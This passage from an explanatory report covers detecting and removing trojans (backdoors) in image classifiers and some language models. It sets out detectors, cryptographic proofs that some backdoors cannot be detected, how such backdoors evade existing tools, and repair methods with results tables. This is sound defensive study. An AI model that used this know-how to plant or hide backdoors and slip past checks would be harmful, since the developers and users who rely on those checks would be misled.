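HTell's results also depend on a kind of reference. To choose the settings and threshold for each network architecture, Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 trojaned models. A developer with an unusual architecture would have to train their own clean and trojaned models before relying on the check, because a wrong threshold could make it useless. Another fast check, which uses only the average weights in the last layer, found all the patch trojans in one architecture and none in another.

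The tests also favoured strong trojans. All the trojaned models had high attack success rates, and the main tests usually used a poison ratio of 10%. In a separate test with a ratio of 1%, HTell caught 43 of 48 trojans, compared with all 48 at 10%. Yu and colleagues do not report a test on trojans that later clean updates had weakened, the case in which Neural Cleanse failed. This check would also miss a trojan outside the head, such as an added branch that overrides the final answer, because the head's responses would not change.

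## Are there trojans that no test can find?

MIST and HTell both miss some trojans, but a better detector might catch them. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, an attacker can build a trojan that every practical detector must miss, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard to solve as they seem. However, these proofs assume limits on what the tester can see, and a developer checking an update often has more information.

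### What "undetectable" means

The proofs use a guessing game. A tester receives one model, which is equally likely to be honest or trojaned, and has to say which it is. The tester's *advantage* is:

advantage = |2 · Pr[correct guess] − 1|

A detector's advantage is the share of trojaned models it flags minus the share of clean models it flags. Flipping a coin gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect detector has an advantage of 1. A detector that flags 70% of trojaned models and 60% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.10, and it is right 55% of the time if half the models are trojaned. A trojan is undetectable if no efficient detector has an advantage much above zero. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

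The trigger in these proofs is usually a small change that the attacker can compute for any input using a secret key, rather than a fixed pattern such as a sticker. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company could then charge applicants to tell them how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the classifier approves the loan.

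### A tester who can only submit inputs

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can put an undetectable trojan into any classifier if the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The trojaned classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature on it. A signature check runs beside the original network and overrides its output if the signature is valid. Making a valid signature requires the private key.

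If each message has a single valid 128-bit signature, a tester who submitted a billion random inputs per second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding a validly signed input. The proof also rules out cleverer searches, provided that *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them.

Without the key, no efficient search can find even one input on which the trojaned and original models disagree. Acceptance tests therefore can't detect the trojan, and trigger reconstruction can find only weaknesses that the original model also had. This remains true if the tester has the weights, but he can then look for the signature check instead. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the check, and according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, anyone who inspects the weights can easily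 discover it.

### A tester who sees the weights

A tester with the weights is harder to fool because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, he can run every query-only test and examine the model's internals too. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some trojans escape even this tester, but only in a restricted class of networks. Their main example has one hidden layer and two possible answers:

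h(x) = sign(Σ w_i cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i)))

The program draws the numbers g_i and b_i at random, and training sets only the output weights w_i. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Adding his key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. If three features contribute 0.8, −0.3 and 0.4, the total changes from 0.9 to about −0.9, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

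The tester sees the architecture, all the weights and the training data. He would still have to solve a hard problem about *lattices* (regular grids of points in many dimensions) to tell the attacker's random numbers from those of an honest trainer. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem.

A second version covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. It relies on the difficulty of *sparse PCA*, the problem of deciding whether a collection of random-looking vectors is pure noise or varies slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates.

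A practical weakness of these trojans is that anyone who obtains an input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key and use it on any other input. A hidden key also doesn't necessarily give the attacker any special power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

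Even a tester with unlimited computing power can detect Bogdanov and colleagues' trojans only slightly better than by guessing. The trojans work in deep networks, but the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n whole-number inputs to m values, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The tester's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so compressing 10,000 values to 100 would limit it to about 0.1. The attacker can turn any input into a different one that gives almost the same output, which could cause false alarms or missed detections, but he cannot choose a target label.

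### The May 2026 result for trained classifiers

Most image classifiers learn all their layers, so these proofs about networks with fixed random layers don't cover them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trojan for trained classifiers, including convolutional networks, and claims that it is provably undetectable. The trojan changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

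Their theorem compares the trojaned model with a *reference model*, which is the clean classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. If sparse PCA is hard, any efficient tester's advantage in telling the two models apart shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider. Knowing the clean classifier's weights doesn't help, because after subtracting them the tester still has to solve the sparse PCA problem.

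The choice of reference model is the weakest point in applying this result to updates. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noise is too small to affect the classifier's answers, so the reference model is clean and flagging it is a false alarm. In their tests, the reference and original models agreed on 97.2% to nearly 100% of pictures. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that training does not naturally produce models with this kind of added noise.

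A developer can reject an update without proving that it is harmful. If honest fine-tuning never leaves this kind of noise, he could reject every update that contains it, and he would lose little by also rejecting a harmless reference model. The theorem does not show whether he could recognise the noise in a real update, where he has no honest copy of the new weights to subtract.

The theorem also gives no figure for a network of a particular size. Measuring clean accuracy is an efficient test, and in Choudhary and colleagues' experiments it often separated the two models. These are averages over ten runs:

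| Network and data | Original accuracy | Reference accuracy | Trojaned accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 94.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 94.4% | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Vision transformer, house numbers | 96.9% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
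| Vision transformer, traffic signs | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

A developer whose version 7 scored 94% on traffic signs would probably question a version 8 that scored 87%. The ResNet-18 networks therefore seem too small for the theorem's limit to describe them. The vision transformer, a different kind of image network, lost at most 1.4 points, so its accuracy would be a much weaker warning.

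### Missed by current tools

Choudhary and colleagues also ran three existing detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, and found an average advantage of 0.12. This shows only that those three failed, whereas the theorem is about every efficient program. Unlike MIST, none of the three compares a model with an earlier version.

The advantage ignores whether a detector flags trojaned networks more or less often than clean ones, so even 0.12 is not a sign of slight skill. On house numbers, Neural Cleanse flagged one of ten trojaned networks of one type and three of ten clean ones, which counts as an advantage of 0.20. In eight of the nine combinations of network and data, FeatureRE flagged either every model or none.

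*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, also from May 2026, tests a different trojan on 16 combinations of network, data and target label. Neural Cleanse missed the trojan in all 16. The paper counts a trojan as detected if the target label is found in at least half of the runs. It conjectures, but does not prove, that detection is infeasible in general. The conjecture covers only a buyer who has no clean model for comparison and cannot train one, so it does not apply to a developer with a trusted earlier version.

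A detector can also fail because it examines only part of the system. In *HAMLOCK*, an attacker who controls the hardware splits a trojan between the chip and the model, so that the model alone gives correct answers.

### The argument that no defence is complete

Hong and colleagues claim that no defence can catch every handcrafted trojan, because an attacker who knows how a defence works can adjust the weights to get around it. They compare the problem to finding malicious code in a compiled program, which no tool can do automatically in every case. They argue for the claim but do not prove it.

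Even if every defence misses some trojans, there may be no single trojan that escapes them all. A developer can run several detectors, keep old update files, and scan them again when better detectors appear. The attacker has to prepare for all of these detectors in advance, including future ones. *HAMLOCK* reports that recent defences still caught earlier attacks designed to leave few traces in the weights.

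Adapting to a defence can also have drawbacks for the attacker. Hong and colleagues note that many defences rely on the trigger being small and working almost every time, so an attacker can evade them by giving up one of these properties. But a larger sticker is easier to see, and a trojan that works less often is less useful.

The comparison with software is only partly right. No tool can analyse every program correctly, because some programs may run forever. A classifier always finishes, and it has a finite number of possible inputs, about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ for a 28-by-28 picture with 256 grey levels. A tester could in principle check them all against the correct labels, but in practice this would take too much computation. The cryptographic proofs address this computational obstacle only for particular networks and comparisons.

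The claim is plausible for automatic tools that examine only the finished weights. It is too strong for defences in general, because a hash comparison catches every change to a file after signing. Hong and colleagues recommend looking beyond the weights, and suggest that suppliers attach a cryptographic proof that they trained the model correctly.

### Evidence from outside the file

Comparing an update with a trusted earlier version can expose some trojans that are undetectable according to the theorems. A direct comparison of the two files would reveal a newly added signature check. It would also reveal tampering with the random weights in the one-layer networks, because honest retraining changes only the output weights. In a convolutional network, honest fine-tuning may change every layer, so the developer needs a statistical comparison such as MIST, with the limits described earlier.

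A record of training can help even without an earlier version. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that let a supplier prove it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers, because the attacker in their one-layer example tampers only with those.

The developer could supply the random numbers, or several servers could generate them together. Suppose three servers each choose a digit and lock it in before seeing the other digits. They add the digits and keep the last digit of the sum. If even one server chooses at random, the result is random, whatever the other two chose.

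Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof also does little for a developer who relies on the supplier's expertise to decide how to train the model, a case that Goldwasser and colleagues leave open. Like a provenance record, it cannot expose pictures that were already poisoned when they arrived.

### Removing a trojan without finding it

A developer may not need to detect a trojan to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

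One earlier defense was to average the classifier's answers over copies of an input with a little noise added. This works only if the trigger changes the input less than the noise does. An attacker can also defeat it by making the model give the wrong answer for every input near the target input, so that the average is wrong too.

The 2024 method runs the model on inputs that the attacker cannot predict. Suppose the correct output for an input x is 3x + 2, and the model is right almost everywhere, but the attacker has changed its output at x = 4 from 14 to 50. To find the correct output there, the developer runs the model on two random inputs instead of x = 4, and gets 5 at x = 1 and 23 at x = 7. The straight line through these two points gives the correct output of 14 at x = 4.

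He repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median. If the attacker has corrupted 1% of inputs, at most 2% of pairs include a bad one, so the median is almost certainly unaffected. When the input has n values instead of one, the points must lie on a line through that input, and each point must look like an ordinary random input on its own.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works when the true labels are close to a linear function, and extend the method to polynomials. Another of their methods produces a complete clean model when the labels follow certain simple rules, such as shallow decision trees. In each case, the model must be accurate on most inputs, which the developer can check with a small random sample. The other assumptions concern the true labels and the distribution of inputs, so the attacker cannot violate them by changing the model.

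The basic linear method also magnifies errors. It guarantees an error below δ only if the model's error is below δ/(20n) on most inputs. For a 28-by-28 picture, n is 784, so the model's error would have to be below δ/15,680.

Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary and show that no such method can work for every kind of data. As far as anyone knows, traffic signs lack the simple structure that the proofs need. A classifier's answers on random pictures do not determine the correct label for a particular stop sign the way two points determine a line.

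## Can a trojan be removed from an updated model?

Suppose the cars already run version 8 of the traffic-sign classifier when the developer learns that it may contain a trojan. He can go back to version 7, retrain from trusted data, or repair version 8 by changing some of its weights.

Going back to version 7 is quickest, provided the developer kept it and trusts it. Retraining means starting from version 7, or from random weights if he trusts no earlier version, and leaving out every suspicious picture. This takes time and clean data. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues report that training the image network AlexNet from scratch takes more than six days, compared with less than an hour for fine-tuning it. Wang and colleagues, who developed Neural Cleanse, note that some users can't retrain because they have only the model and some validation pictures. Repair is mainly useful to these users,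 and to a developer who wants to keep an improvement that came with version 8.

### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning works best when a trojan has filters of its own. The developer:

1. runs clean pictures through the network and records the average output of each filter in the last convolutional layer;
2. removes filters one at a time, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit;
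3. fine-tunes the remaining network on clean pictures.

Pruning first removes filters that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, then those that only the trigger activates, and then those that clean inputs need. Liu and colleagues had to remove 68% to 82% of the filters before the trojans stopped working. When they accepted an accuracy loss of about 4%, pruning alone lowered attack success from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

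Pruning alone fails if the trojan shares filters with the main task. For a speech trojan of this kind, Liu and colleagues had to give up 55% of clean accuracy to get the same protection. Fine-tuning helps here, because clean pictures activate the shared filters and so change their weights. The full procedure gave these results:

| Task | Trojan's filters | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
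| Faces | Separate | 97.8% → 97.8% | 100% → 0% |
| Faces | Shared | 97.4% → 97.7% | 99.8% → 0% |
| Speech | Separate | 99.0% → 98.8% | 77.0% → 2.0% |
| Speech | Shared | 98.8% → 98.6% | 78.0% → 0% |
| Traffic signs | Separate | 84.9% → 87.3% | 99.1% → 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Shared | 82.0% → 87.4% | 89.9% → 36.6% |

The traffic-sign trojans only had to cause a wrong label of any kind, which is easier than causing a particular one. Even so, leaving a trigger that works about a third of the time is a poor result for a car. Wang and colleagues also found that fine-pruning rapidly reduced accuracy on their own network for German traffic signs.

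### Unlearning a reconstructed trigger

If trigger reconstruction has produced a suspicious patch, the developer can teach the network to ignore it. Wang and colleagues took a clean 10% sample of the original training data, added the patch to a fifth of those pictures, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned for one epoch. For one of the face networks they used all the training data, because there was so little. They then tested the repaired networks with the attacker's real trigger:

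| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Attack success after fine-tuning on clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.5% → 97.7% | 99.9% → 0.6% | 93.4% |
| German traffic signs | 96.5% → 92.9% | 97.4% → 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Faces (YouTube) | 97.5% → 97.9% | 97.2% → 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 95.7% → 97.4% | 97.0% → 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Faces, TrojanNN square | 70.8% → 79.2% | 99.9% → 3.7% | 10.9% |
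| Faces, TrojanNN watermark | 71.4% → 78.8% | 97.6% → 0% | 0% |

In the sticker example, training with patched pictures lowers v much faster than training on clean pictures alone. With only clean pictures, weight decay takes about 129,000 steps to bring v from 10 to 5.25, at a learning rate of 0.01 without momentum. A picture of a stop sign with the sticker and the correct label pushes v down directly, so if a fifth of the pictures carry the sticker, v reaches 5.25 in roughly 3,000 steps.

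The developer could also use the reconstructed patch to decide which neurons to prune, by removing those that respond most differently to patched and clean pictures. On German traffic signs, removing 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer cut attack success to nearly zero and lowered clean accuracy by about five percentage points. Pruning worked badly on the network with the TrojanNN square, where the attacker's trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time afterward. The reconstructed patch succeeded only 10.1% of the time, so a developer who had only that patch would have thought the repair had nearly worked.

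While preparing a repair, a defender can block pictures that strongly activate the trojan's neurons. Wang and colleagues tested such a filter, set so that it wrongly rejected 5% of clean pictures. It missed less than 2% of triggered pictures in the four networks with BadNets trojans, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two with TrojanNN trojans. Wrongly rejecting 5% of clean road signs may also be too much for a car.

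### Adversarial neuron pruning

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) described a way to find a trojan's neurons without reconstructing the trigger. Wu and Wang noticed that small changes to a trojaned network's neurons can make it give the target label to clean pictures.

For example, suppose the sticker-detecting unit has a weighted sum of 1.9 on a clean stop sign and a bias of −2, so it outputs 0. If its weights grow by 20% and its bias shrinks by 20%, its output becomes 2.28 − 1.6 = 0.68. With v = 10, this adds 6.8 to the "speed limit" logit, more than the 5.25 needed to change the answer.

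The method gives each neuron a mask value m, which starts at 1 and multiplies the neuron's weights. The program alternates between two steps. It first looks for the small relative changes, δ to the weights and ξ to the biases, that raise the loss on clean pictures most. It then adjusts the masks to lower:

α·L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α)·L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

The first term keeps the network accurate, and the second makes it resist the changes. At the end, the program removes every neuron whose mask has fallen below a threshold and does no fine-tuning. ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons to choose from, compared with 11 million weights, so the method needs little data.

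Wu and Wang tested adversarial neuron pruning on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images and six attacks. Attack success fell from 93–100% to at most 4%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average. Fine-pruning with the same 500 images reduced clean accuracy by 2.0 points and left a blended trigger working 65.4% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.02 lowered attack success to about 10% or less for every attack, but it reduced clean accuracy by 7.0 points.

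### Comparisons from 2026

Later tests on the same kind of network were less favourable. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* compares repair methods on eight attacks against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, giving each repair 5% of the training data (2,500 clean pictures). The first two columns below are averages over all eight attacks. The last three show attack success for a patch attack and two attacks that leave the labels correct, SIG and Narcissus.

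| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Patch (BadNets) | SIG | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Neural Cleanse unlearning | 89.2% | 28.1% | 1.4% | 99.6% | 80.9% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 85.8% | 15.3% | 0.2% | 12.0% | 97.5% |
| I-BAU | 86.8% | 33.8% | 1.5% | 93.6% | 99.7% |
| SAU | 83.8% | 10.0% | 2.4% | 35.2% | 10.3% |
| BI-BAU | 85.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 2.2% |

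I-BAU, SAU and BI-BAU all compute pixel changes that fool the network, then train it to label the changed images correctly. BI-BAU, the paper's own method, looks for changes that resemble the trigger and leave the image's main content alone. Attacks rarely succeed after BI-BAU is applied, but it lowered clean accuracy by 10.5 points on the network with the SIG trojan.

Every method in the table removes the patch, so a developer who tested a repair only on patches would learn little about the harder cases. Adversarial neuron pruning probably fails on Narcissus because the trojan and the main task rely on the same features. Results also vary, both between studies and within the 2026 paper. Wu and Wang reported 0.3% attack success for SIG with 500 pictures, while the table shows 12.0% with five times as many. In the 2026 paper, another method, BTI-DBF, leaves a blended trigger working 5.6% of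 the time in one table and 82.6% in another, so small differences between methods are a poor basis for choosing one.

Fine-pruning is missing from that comparison, but Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, included it in tests of six methods, also with 5% clean data. They looked at accuracy class by class. These are the results for networks with a BadNets trojan:

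| Data | Repair | Attack success after repair | Change in clean accuracy | Largest loss in one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-pruning | 2.2% | 0.0 points | 1.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial neuron pruning | 5.1% | −1.2 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fine-pruning | 3.7% | −0.6 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial neuron pruning | 5.7% | −1.9 | 52.0 |
| Traffic signs | Fine-pruning | 0.0% | +0.9 | 10.7 |
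| Traffic signs | Adversarial neuron pruning | 3.4% | −0.3 | 7.1 |

The attack success rates are low partly because of how Song and colleagues chose the strength of each repair. They tried several strengths, discarded those that left attack success above 10%, and, of the rest, kept the one that left the model most accurate. A developer cannot choose this way without the attacker's trigger, which is needed to measure attack success.

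The last column is more useful to the developer. On traffic signs, I-BAU lowered overall accuracy by one point but lowered accuracy on the worst-affected sign by 29.4 points. In a balanced test with 43 classes, a loss of 29.4 points in one class lowers the average by only 29.4/43 = 0.7 points, and gains in other classes can offset even that. The 52-point loss was in the trojan's target class, but in 36 of 48 combinations of data, attack and repair, the target class was never the worst affected. The developer therefore has to compare accuracy on every class before and after a repair, giving more weight to important classes such as stop signs.

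### The trojan's return

Like the network that Sha and colleagues fine-tuned, other repaired networks can relearn a trojan quickly. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained repaired networks for five more epochs on 1,000 pictures, a few of them poisoned. Attack success returned to an average of about 82% in networks repaired by adversarial neuron pruning and about 85% in those repaired by feature shift tuning, which is based on fine-tuning. It stayed low in networks that had never contained a trojan and received the same training.

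The 2026 comparison includes this test too, averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Repair | Attack success after repair | After retraining with a few poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| BI-BAU | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger and correct labels | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The averages hide large differences. After adversarial neuron pruning, the patch trojan returned to only 3.6%, but after SAU it returned to 96.9%.

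According to Min and colleagues, most repairs leave the weights too close to the trojaned ones. In the sticker example, a repair might lower v from 10 to 5. The sticker would no longer change the answer, but raising v by just over 0.25 would bring the trojan back. A network with no sticker detector would first have to form one. Min and colleagues' repair method pushes the weights further from the trojaned ones by computing gradients at points between the repaired and the trojaned network.

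The retraining data in these tests contained poisoned pictures, so the tests do not show that an ordinary clean update revives a trojan. But an attacker who can still supply data might revive one. If the developer repairs version 8 but keeps using the same contractor, a handful of stickered signs in the next batch might be enough. Some later changes could strengthen a trojan without new poisoned data. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes a trojan designed to grow stronger when the developer makes a model forget some of its ordinary training data. Its success rate more than doubled in some cases, but that model had not been repaired first.

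Min and colleagues also found a way to revive trojans without changing the repaired network. For each picture containing the trigger, they computed an extra faint pattern that imitates the effect of retraining. In the 2026 comparison, this raised average attack success to 45.0% after adversarial neuron pruning and to 5.8% after BI-BAU. The method changes each picture's pixels individually, so it mainly suits attackers who can submit digital files.

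The results in the last row of the table are encouraging for developers who have found the poisoned pictures, because they have the real trigger and don't need to reconstruct it. They can add it to clean pictures, keep the correct labels, and train the model on them. Clean accuracy fell by three points on average in those tests. The repair did not last against a reflection trigger, whose success rate rose back to 70.8%.

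### Merging and substitution

Another kind of repair uses weights from other models. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes averaging the weights of a trojaned text classifier with those of several other models. The other models may contain trojans too, as long as the triggers differ. If three models have the same architecture, and the sticker weight is 10 in one and 0 in the other two, the average is 3.3, which is too small to change the answer.

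A developer with no suitable model for merging can make one. *Lethe* (2025) fine-tunes a clean language model on a small amount of data and merges it with the trojaned one, either by taking a weighted average of their parameters or by combining only each model's parameter changes from a common starting point.

Merging can also preserve the trojan. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a merged model typically inherits the abilities of its source models, and its experiments suggest that it inherits trojans too. In the sticker example, a trojan with v = 20 would have a weight of 6.7 after averaging three models and would still work.

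The traffic-sign developer's obvious choice is to average version 8 with version 7. This halves the weight delta, which lowers v from 10 to 5, but it also halves the changes from which the network learned about snow. Liu and colleagues' fine-pruned networks, by contrast, kept their full training on clean pictures.

*Module substitution* copies whole parts, such as layers, from one model into another. In the guided form, the developer chooses the parts by checking how each replacement affects ordinary accuracy and the suspected trojan. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) describes a related method. Replacing version 8's layer that contains the sticker detector with the same layer from version 7 would remove the detector completely, whereas averaging only weakens it. But the later layers have adapted to the outputs of version 8's layer, so the developer might have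 to fine-tune the result. The merging studies described here concern language models, and their results may not carry over to a small convolutional classifier.

### Weighing lost accuracy against the trojan

Suppose version 8 misreads 4% of clean pictures and its trojan always works. A repair raises the error to 6% and lowers attack success to 5%. Version 7 has no trojan but misreads 8%, because it never learned about snow. If one triggered picture appears for every 1,000 clean ones, and a successful attack does h times as much harm as an ordinary error, the harm per 1,000 clean pictures is:

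harm = 1,000 × error rate + h × attack success rate

| Choice | Error rate | Attack success | Harm if h = 100 | Harm if h = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep version 8 | 4% | 100% | 140 | 1,040 |
| Repair version 8 | 6% | 5% | 65 | 110 |
| Return to version 7 | 8% | 0% | 80 | 80 |

Repairing the model is better than reverting the update only when h is below 400. Liu and colleagues scored repairs by subtracting attack success from clean accuracy, which is equivalent to setting h to 1,000 here.

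The 5% is the least certain number in the table. With h = 100, repair stops being worthwhile once the remaining attack success exceeds 20%. In the 2026 comparison, the remaining attack success averaged 15% after adversarial neuron pruning and 28% after Neural Cleanse unlearning. Developers who don't have the real trigger can't measure whether their repaired model is below the 20% limit. They also can't estimate how often the trigger will appear, because the attacker decides that.

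Going back to version 7 is therefore the better choice when the developer trusts it, doesn't know the real trigger and expects a successful attack to do serious harm. It also removes trojans that these repairs may leave in place, such as an extra branch in the graph. Repair makes more sense when he has the real trigger, or when every version he still has may contain the trojan.

How much accuracy is lost by going back to version 7 depends on what the update fixed. Suppose snow-covered signs make up 10% of the pictures, and version 7 misreads 44% of them but only 4% of the others. That averages to the 8% in the table, but a car in a warm region loses no accuracy, while a car in the mountains misreads almost half the snow-covered signs it sees. The developer could return only the warm-region cars to version 7 and switch off sign recognition in the mountain cars until he has something better.

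He should replace only the classifier, because the same package may have fixed other faults. The old weights need their own label list and settings, and a new version number because the cars refuse older releases. The snow fault will return until version 9 is ready, which he can make by fine-tuning version 7 on winter pictures he has checked.
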